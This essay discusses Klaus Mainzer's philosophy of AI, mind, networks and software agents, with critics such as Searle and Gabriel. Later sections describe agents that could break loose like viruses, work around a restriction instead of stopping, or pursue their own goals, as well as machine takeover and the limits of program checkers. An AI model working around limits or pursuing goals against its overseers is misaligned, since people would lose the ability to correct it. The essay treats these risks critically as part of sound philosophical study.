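If 80 of 100 points are correct, $m$ is 0.6. As the network restores the letter, $m$ rises to 1. Mainzer interprets mental states in the same way, as stable large-scale patterns that arise when neurons interact. He writes in 2015 that a single neuron is "dumb" and cannot think, feel or perceive.

This explains how a brain can recognise a face without a central program, which the classical model leaves obscure. It also avoids the homunculus fallacy, which the philosopher Geert Keil criticises in cognitive science. The fallacy is to explain a person's ability by attributing the same ability to a part of that person, as if a little man in the head were looking at the pictures.

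Beyond such cases the account is largely analogy. Mainzer acknowledges that describing recognition as a phase transition, a change like that in the cooling iron, rests on a "formal analogy" with equations from other sciences, and he calls the brain "perhaps the most speculative" application of complex systems. We can calculate $m$ in the Hopfield network because we know the stored letter, but nobody has an equivalent formula for grief or for the thought that tomorrow is Tuesday. Mainzer's later evidence is that brain scans show different patterns for different mental states, and that researchers have begun to decode what people see or hear from these patterns. This evidence establishes a correlation, which a supporter of the classical model can also accept.

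Brüntrup also presents an argument for the classical model from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. Anyone who can think "Peter loves the girl" can also think "the girl loves Peter". We would expect this if thoughts consist of parts that the mind can rearrange, whereas a network could in principle learn one without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the brain's network implements a symbol system. Mainzer partly accommodates their view when he later calls for a hybrid AI that uses both rules and learning.

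### Solving problems, thinking and being conscious

Mainzer defines intelligence without mentioning consciousness. He calls a system intelligent if it can solve problems efficiently and on its own, and the degree of its intelligence depends on its independence, the efficiency of its method and the complexity of the problem. The 2015 article cites his 2003 book on AI for this definition, so he very likely held it when he wrote *Computerphilosophie*. He rejects Turing's test, which asks whether people can tell a machine's answers from a human's, because it uses human beings as the standard for everything and leaves "human intelligence" undefined.

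By this standard a stick insect is somewhat intelligent. No central computer controls its six legs, but when one gets stuck, the others adjust. IBM's Watson, which beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, is intelligent in another way. It ran thousands of known language-analysis algorithms in parallel and calculated which answer was most probable. Mainzer takes Watson as proof that a system can understand meanings without being conscious, which is a contentious claim.

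In November 2026, AI helped solve a far harder problem. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). On Mainzer's definition this is intelligence of a very high degree, though not complete independence. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

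Whether the Riemann proof also shows that Claude thinks depends on what thinking is. If thinking means reasoning step by step to a correct conclusion, the proof is excellent evidence that Claude thinks. But in *Der Sinn des Denkens* ("The sense of thinking"), the philosopher Markus Gabriel (2018) regards thinking as a sense, like sight or hearing. He argues that words for thinking essentially refer to something biological, a view he calls biological externalism. On this view, computers don't think, however well they perform. The proof does not refute him, since he had already granted that programs produce proofs the best mathematicians can barely follow.

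Gabriel's position has a weakness. If "thinking" refers by definition to a biological process, the claim that computers don't think follows from the meaning of the word, and they may still do something just as good. In a September 2026 interview with the German news service hpd, *Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen* ("Present-day AI is only a dangerous toy in human hands"), the neuroinformatician Christoph von der Malsburg set a different standard. He defined intelligence as the successful pursuit of goals in changing situations, which squirrels and pigeons manage from birth and present-day AI, in his view, does not. The Riemann proof is hardly evidence against this view either, since Alpöge didn't ask Claude to pursue goals in a changing environment such as a forest.

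We learn nothing about consciousness from the proof. The program that checked it went through millions of lines correctly, but hardly anyone thinks the program felt anything.

### The argument for artificial consciousness

Mainzer's argument in the 1998 article has four steps:

1. Matter itself does not make consciousness possible. Its organisation and the laws of its dynamics do.
2. Other systems can model this organisation, so the human brain is only one example of it.
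3. Artificial consciousness therefore "cannot be excluded in principle".
4. In the long run it becomes an ethical question whether people want an artificial evolution that is open-ended and unpredictable.

Many philosophers in Germany disagreed. In July 2003, three months before *Computerphilosophie*, the publisher of Mainzer's AI book brought out *Ist der Geist berechenbar?* ("Is the mind computable?"), a collection of essays against machine models of the mind. Brüntrup's chapter bears most directly on step 1. He considers functionalism indispensable as a method, because science can only study the mind through its causes and effects, but he thinks it fails as a theory of what the mind *is*. One can imagine a zombie, a being with exactly the organisation of a human but no experience. If such a being is possible, organisation doesn't guarantee consciousness.

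The usual reply is that imagination is a poor guide to what is possible. People can imagine that water isn't H₂O, but it is, and nothing else could be water. Brüntrup answers that pain is different, because another liquid could look like water, but whatever feels exactly like pain is pain. Mainzer can reply more easily, since he needs only a law of nature that links a certain organisation with consciousness in this world, whether or not zombies exist in some other possible world. Even David Chalmers, the philosopher who made zombies famous, believes that such a law exists. But nobody has found it, so step 1 remains a hypothesis.

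Step 2 is the weakest, because "model" can mean two things. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room illustrates this. In it, a man who knows no Chinese receives questions in Chinese and uses a rulebook to look up which characters to send back. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand any of the Chinese. Searle argues that a computer does the same, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. According to Tobias Müller's review in Forschung Frankfurt (2005), Klaus Fischer makes the same point in the 2003 collection when he argues that the rules for combining symbols do not contain their meaning.

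Mainzer could reply that the man is like a neuron. No neuron understands Chinese, but a brain can, so perhaps the whole room does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outside the room. He would then be the whole system but still wouldn't know what the characters mean. Simply replacing the rules with a neural network doesn't help either, since the man could calculate the network's states with pencil and paper. Mainzer's better reply is that a mind needs a body and a history of dealing with things, so that the word for "cup" is connected with cups. This makes a difference to meaning, but less clearly to experience.

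Mainzer's own model of emotions has the same difficulty. He treats joy, sadness and other basic emotions as nodes in a network that strengthen or weaken each other, and adds the influence of hormones, hunger and the previous state. In a much simplified version, the next value of joy might be 0.9 times current joy minus 0.5 times current sadness. If bad news raises sadness to 0.7, joy drops from 0.6 to 0.19. A spreadsheet can calculate this without feeling anything, and Mainzer agrees that his model is only mathematical so far. But he says that nothing prevents engineers from building a neurochemical system with sensors that feels what the equations describe, though perhaps not quite as humans do.

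Mainzer is closer to his critics here than he seems. Gabriel compares a simulation of thinking to a Michelin map of France, which is not France. Mainzer can accept this, because his neurochemical system would actually think rather than simulate thinking. Searle denied only that a program is enough for thinking, and allowed that an artificial system with the same causal powers as a brain could think. Gabriel's claim that thinking is biological doesn't exclude a living thing made in a laboratory. So Mainzer's argument may well support artificial consciousness in wetware, but it gives much less reason to expect it in an ordinary computer, where the organisation exists mainly in the program.

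Mainzer claims very little in step 3. Brüntrup distinguishes between what people can positively conceive and what they merely cannot rule out, and artificial consciousness as Mainzer describes it in 1998 belongs to the second kind. In 2015 Mainzer goes further and calls machines that really have mental states technically quite conceivable, but his sketch of a neurochemical system hardly justifies this.

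A real possibility of harm is reason enough to ask the ethical question, even without proof. In 1998 Mainzer worries about an evolution that people can't forecast. In 2015 he worries about the systems themselves, and asks how far engineers should develop a capacity to feel if they want to avoid needless suffering. To answer that, they would have to know when a system feels something. Mainzer points out that doctors have good tests for aspects and degrees of consciousness, for example after an accident or under medication. Those tests work because researchers could compare brain activity with what people said they had experienced. But a machine that has learned from human writing can produce the same reports whether or not it feels anything.

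## What happens to people when society runs on computer networks?

In his essay on the knowledge society, Mainzer turns from the single intelligent machine to networks and their effects on people. Computer scientists had begun to speak of distributed artificial intelligence, in which many programs on many computers solve problems together. Mainzer thinks people already live and work partly in "virtual net worlds", where they store their knowledge, do business and look for entertainment.

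### From digits to decisions

Mainzer uses an exchange rate from the days of the German mark to explain how knowledge differs from the data that flow through a network. The digits 1, 8 and 1 can be combined under the rules for writing numbers to form 1.81, which is a piece of data. It becomes information in the context of exchange rates, where a traveller learns from it that a dollar costs 1.81 marks. It becomes knowledge when someone connects it with the laws of the currency market and can use it to act successfully, for instance when closing a deal in the United States.

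Suppose a German firm spends 170,000 marks building a machine and sells it to an American customer for $100,000, payable in three months. At 1.81 marks to the dollar, the firm makes a profit of 11,000 marks. If the dollar falls to 1.65 marks before the customer pays, the firm loses 5,000 marks. The traveller's information doesn't help here, but someone who understands how exchange rates move can ask for payment in marks or agree a fixed rate with a bank in advance.

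Mainzer defines knowledge as information that people have connected and weighted to solve problems and plan actions. The definition is practical, but it doesn't require the information to be true. A trader with a false theory of the currency market has also connected and weighted information, and may make money for a year by luck. Most philosophers would deny that such a trader knows how the market works, and Mainzer's definition doesn't explain why. This omission matters on a network because false information spreads there as easily as true information.

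Mainzer adds a further stage at the end of the essay. If people manage to combine knowledge with law and ethics, they will be wise in Plato's sense as well as knowledgeable. He presents this as a hope and doesn't describe how to reach it.

### Virtual reality and the virtual patient

Mainzer uses "virtual reality" broadly. He mostly means computer-generated scenes that people can look at and explore. Physicists let virtual galaxies collide, and engineers in different countries work on the same car prototype, which exists only in the network. But he also applies "virtual" to banks, department stores and works of art that exist only online. The philosopher David Chalmers defines the term more narrowly in *Realität+* (2023), the German edition of his *Reality+*. He requires virtual reality to be computer-generated, interactive and immersive, which excludes an online bank. Immersive means that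 users see and hear a three-dimensional world as if they were inside it.

The virtual patient is a set of interactive 3D graphics of the human body. Students learn from it, and doctors use it for diagnosis and for planning treatment. Mainzer says that it is of course still a visual projection and does not replace the sick person. He gives no reason, but an obvious one is that the model contains only what someone has measured and programmed. A surgeon can try an incision ten times on the model and choose the best, but still has to operate on the patient, and an allergy that nobody recorded will show up only then.

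Chalmers seems to disagree, since he argues that virtual objects are real and that what happens in virtual reality really happens. During the pandemic he met other philosophers in virtual worlds every week. These were real meetings, and one of the philosophers said it was just like a coffee break at a conference. Some of Mainzer's own examples support Chalmers, because anyone who buys a book in a virtual shop has really bought it and owes real money.

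The two views are still compatible. A network can hold the agreement and records that make up a purchase, but an illness happens in a body, so Chalmers can call the virtual patient a real digital object without calling it ill. A simulated person with a simulated brain, which he also considers possible, would be a much harder case because it might be conscious.

### Is society a global brain?

Mainzer writes that the knowledge society seems to be developing like a global brain, in which people communicate over computer networks as nerve cells do over nerves. He mentions that some already speak of a new superorganism in which people and machines grow together.

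Mainzer agrees that no single person can control a society's communication networks, just as no single cell controls the brain. But he rejects the idea that people are like the cells, because people have consciousness and feelings, and they plan and think. This difference matters more than he suggests, because people, unlike nerve cells, can learn that their network has a harmful pattern and then change its rules or stop using it.

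In the 1998 article on artificial life, Mainzer describes networks as "computational ecologies" that have no central control and whose parts act on incomplete knowledge and delayed information. He expects them to behave like other nonlinear systems, so they may settle down, oscillate or become chaotic.

Delay alone can cause trouble, as a small example shows. A hundred programs share two servers, with 60 on server A and 40 on server B. Once a minute, every program receives the latest count and moves to the server that was less busy. After the first count all 100 are on B, after the next all 100 are on A, and they keep switching in this way indefinitely. Each move is sensible given the information available, but together the programs overload one server and leave the other idle. If only a tenth of the programs on the busier server move each time, the numbers soon stay close to 50 on each.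 The load can therefore be balanced without anyone directing the individual programs, provided someone chooses a suitable rule.

Mainzer also applies the vocabulary of nonlinear systems to the economy. Knowledge, unlike steel, costs little to move, so cities and regions have to compete for it and for the capital and skilled people that go with it. He says they must literally become "attractors" to survive. The economic point is reasonable, but "literally" is wrong, because an attractor in mathematics is a state towards which a system moves by its own laws, while a city that builds a university has made a political decision.

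Mainzer expects more teamwork, even in the humanities, and more need for people who can think across subjects. He thinks social and linguistic skills will remain in demand because computers can only partly take them over. He says much less about people who cannot move or retrain, or whose region loses the competition.

### Software agents, weak and strong

No single user can cope with the amount of data in these networks, and Mainzer thinks conventional search engines are not enough. He expects software agents to help. One kind stays on the user's computer and learns, for instance, which emails matter. Another travels through the network and searches data where it is stored, which also saved money in 2000, when time online was expensive. If it doesn't find its target, it can switch to a related search by itself, perhaps after a hint from the provider's agent, which works like an electronic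 librarian.

In what Mainzer calls weak agent technology, people give the program its goals. The program chooses how to reach them, reacts to changes in the network and exchanges information with other programs. His example is an investment agent that applies rules about good and bad news from the stock market and suggests what to buy or sell. Weak agent technology was the only kind that existed when he wrote.

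A strong agent would learn and adapt, pursue its own goals, have a structure of motives and register its own identity. Mainzer mainly explains how it could learn. Engineers can combine a neural network with "fuzzy" rules, which allow something to be true to a degree. An agent that helps a user book flights might start by treating a 6:45 flight as "too early" to degree 0.8 and an 8:00 flight to degree 0.2, then adjust these numbers as it records which flights the user books.

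But a program that learns a user's taste still serves the user's goals, and Mainzer doesn't explain why anyone would want to give it other goals. He comes closest in a remark about intuition. When people face too many options, they rely on a good feeling they associate with similar past decisions, and he thinks programs with a kind of emotional intelligence would navigate the web more successfully. This is a reason to make agents better at pursuing the goals they are given, but not a reason to let them choose their own.

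Mainzer also notes that agents communicate in a language, KQML, based on the theory of speech acts. According to this theory, developed by the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, people who speak are intentionally doing something, such as asking or promising. Applying the theory to software agents sits awkwardly with Searle's Chinese room argument, which is meant to show that a program can exchange perfect messages without meaning anything by them. An agent's "promise" to deliver a file may work well enough in practice, but if the file never arrives, the customer will complain to the company that runs the agent.

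Mainzer expects virtual agents to become as indispensable to networks as microorganisms are to the human body. He also warns that they could break loose as computer viruses if security problems remain unsolved. Even agents that don't spread like viruses could overstep their limits, for instance by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

### What technical co-evolution could mean

The passage on agents is also the best clue to the meaning of "independent technical co-evolution" in the summary of *Computerphilosophie*. Mainzer suggests that a population of agents could evolve, with selection depending on how well they solve the tasks people set or how well they adapt to a constantly changing network. He presents these criteria as alternatives without comparing them, but they can conflict. Users delete an email filter that works badly, while a computer virus may be well adapted to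 the network even though it does nothing useful for the people whose machines it infects.

Technical evolution resembles dog breeding when people choose which programs survive, but it is more like the evolution of city rats when programs survive because they are good at spreading. Rats also develop alongside humans and partly independently of them. Mainzer has something like breeding in mind, since he expects engineers to use human evolution as a guide for improving the contact between people and virtual services. His question of how computing systems "can, should or may" develop is most urgent for programs that survive by spreading, because their survival doesn't depend on being useful to anyone.

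### Who is in control?

In 1998 Mainzer wrote that societies have become so complex that people must hand over more and more control functions to artificially intelligent systems. He mentioned, as a possible final outcome, the "horrifying vision" of a separate robotic world that enslaves human culture. He said human responsibility is "not abolished, but restricted", since no one can forecast or control the collective effects of complex systems in the long run. Two years later he insisted that people must still set the goals towards which their computer networks develop, and that these networks should be a humane service to society.

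These statements fit together if setting goals doesn't require steering every step. No one directs all the cars in a country, but a parliament can set a speed limit, see whether fewer people die and then change the limit. It doesn't need a thirty-year forecast, because it can correct its mistakes. The rule for the two servers works the same way. Mainzer doesn't spell this out, but it is the most plausible way to reconcile his claims.

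It works only as long as people can still intervene. If they hand over the functions they need to make corrections, they have no way to enforce their goals. Mainzer doesn't say which functions people should keep. Strong agents make this worse, because a program with its own goals may not serve the goals people set. In the essay, he concedes that virtual worlds could develop a momentum that nobody can control, even with agents' help.

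Mainzer also doesn't make clear who "we humans" are. He appeals to the responsible citizen in a democracy, but citizens don't decide how a bank's software works, and Mainzer hardly mentions the companies and governments that do. He paid more attention to power later, in *Die Berechnung der Welt* ("The calculation of the world", 2014). TUM's summary of the book refers to Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance and describes an insatiable surveillance machinery that has people in its grip.

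The idea of "restricted" responsibility also needs qualifying. Users of the two servers can hardly be blamed for the overload, but the engineer who wrote the rule could have tested it. Anyone who releases a system knowing that its behaviour is unpredictable has more reason to take precautions. Mainzer comes close to saying this when he writes that good individual intentions are not enough and that people have to consider the nonlinear effects of their technology.

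This helps explain a claim in the summary of Mainzer's 2003 book on AI, that AI systems will pose a more urgent ethical challenge than the gene technology of the day. At the time, Germans were arguing fiercely about cloning and embryonic stem cells. The summary gives no argument for the claim, but Mainzer's view of networks suggests one. Governments can license and inspect a gene laboratory, but software costs almost nothing to copy and spreads through a network that no one runs. The argument is weaker for AI systems that need enormous data centres, which governments can also inspect.

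### "When do the machines take over?"

Mainzer raised the question of control in the title of a later book, *Künstliche Intelligenz – Wann übernehmen die Maschinen?* The first edition, Mainzer (2016), opens with an imagined working day. Susanne, a voice in the narrator's smartphone, wishes him good morning and reminds him, kindly but firmly, of the exercise his doctor prescribed. His car drives itself to Frankfurt while he reads the newspaper. He is about to travel to Tokyo and wants to ask his business partner there not to book him into a robot hotel again, because in private life he prefers human attention.

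Mainzer adds that none of this is science fiction. The machines have taken over the driving and much of the office work, while the narrator still decides where to go and how to live. Susanne is a borderline case because, when she insists on exercise, she pursues a goal that a doctor set and the narrator would rather forget, so even a weak agent can put pressure on its user when someone else sets its goal.

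Mainzer gives no date in answer to the title question. For everyday tasks, he says it has already happened, writing in the preface that AI has long dominated our lives without many people noticing. He is more skeptical of the "singularity", the moment when, according to believers in Silicon Valley, AI will replace human beings, and replies that even a superintelligence would be subject to the laws of logic, mathematics and physics. He also calls for people to shape technology deliberately and to consider what purpose and benefit it should have. In his view, AI must prove itself as a service to society, which he calls its "ethical measure".

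The reply about logic and physics is less reassuring than it sounds, because a machine can obey the laws of both and still be dangerous. It doesn't have to solve the halting problem to do harm, and the same laws limit the people who want to check it. Suppose a checking program could always tell whether a program will ever send a forbidden message. Someone could take any program without network access and add an instruction to send the message as its last step. The modified program would send the message if and only if the original program stopped, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. People can still prove that particular programs are safe, but no method works for all of them. The case for reassurance therefore depends mostly on Mainzer's call to shape technology.

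The second edition of *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Mainzer, 2019) added a section on quantum computers and one chapter each on AI safety and responsibility. In the safety chapter, Mainzer calls neural networks a "black box". In the essay of 2000, people lost track of what was happening because so many programs interacted, but now a single program could be too complex to follow. If a self-driving car brakes too late, a court will want to know whether the cause was a sensor, the training data or something else, which is hard to work out from millions of connection strengths. Mainzer therefore asks for more explanation and a clearer attribution of causes and effects, so that courts and others can settle who is responsible.

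The chapter on responsibility covers China's "social score" and the worldwide competition between value systems. In the preface, Mainzer asks how people can defend their individual freedoms in a world of AI, and he wants Europe to compete with its moral values as well as its technology. This makes "humane service" more specific. A system that scores citizens may serve a state efficiently, so it matters whom the system serves. In his 2025 essay on the limits of AI, his standard is human dignity and autonomy as democratic constitutions guarantee them. He also points out that testing finds only some of a program's errors, and he wants formal proofs for systems that people's safety depends on.

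The third edition, called *Artificial Intelligence* in English, appeared in August 2026. According to its summary, AI now goes beyond the statistical optimisation of data and is beginning to explain and to make decisions. This is a marked change from the 2025 essay, where Mainzer wrote that chatbots lacked logical and causal reasoning. His ethical demand has stayed the same, and the German summary at TUM again raises the question of how people can shape AI so that it serves them. But a system that explains its decisions can also persuade people to accept them, which makes it harder to tell whether people are still setting the goals themselves.
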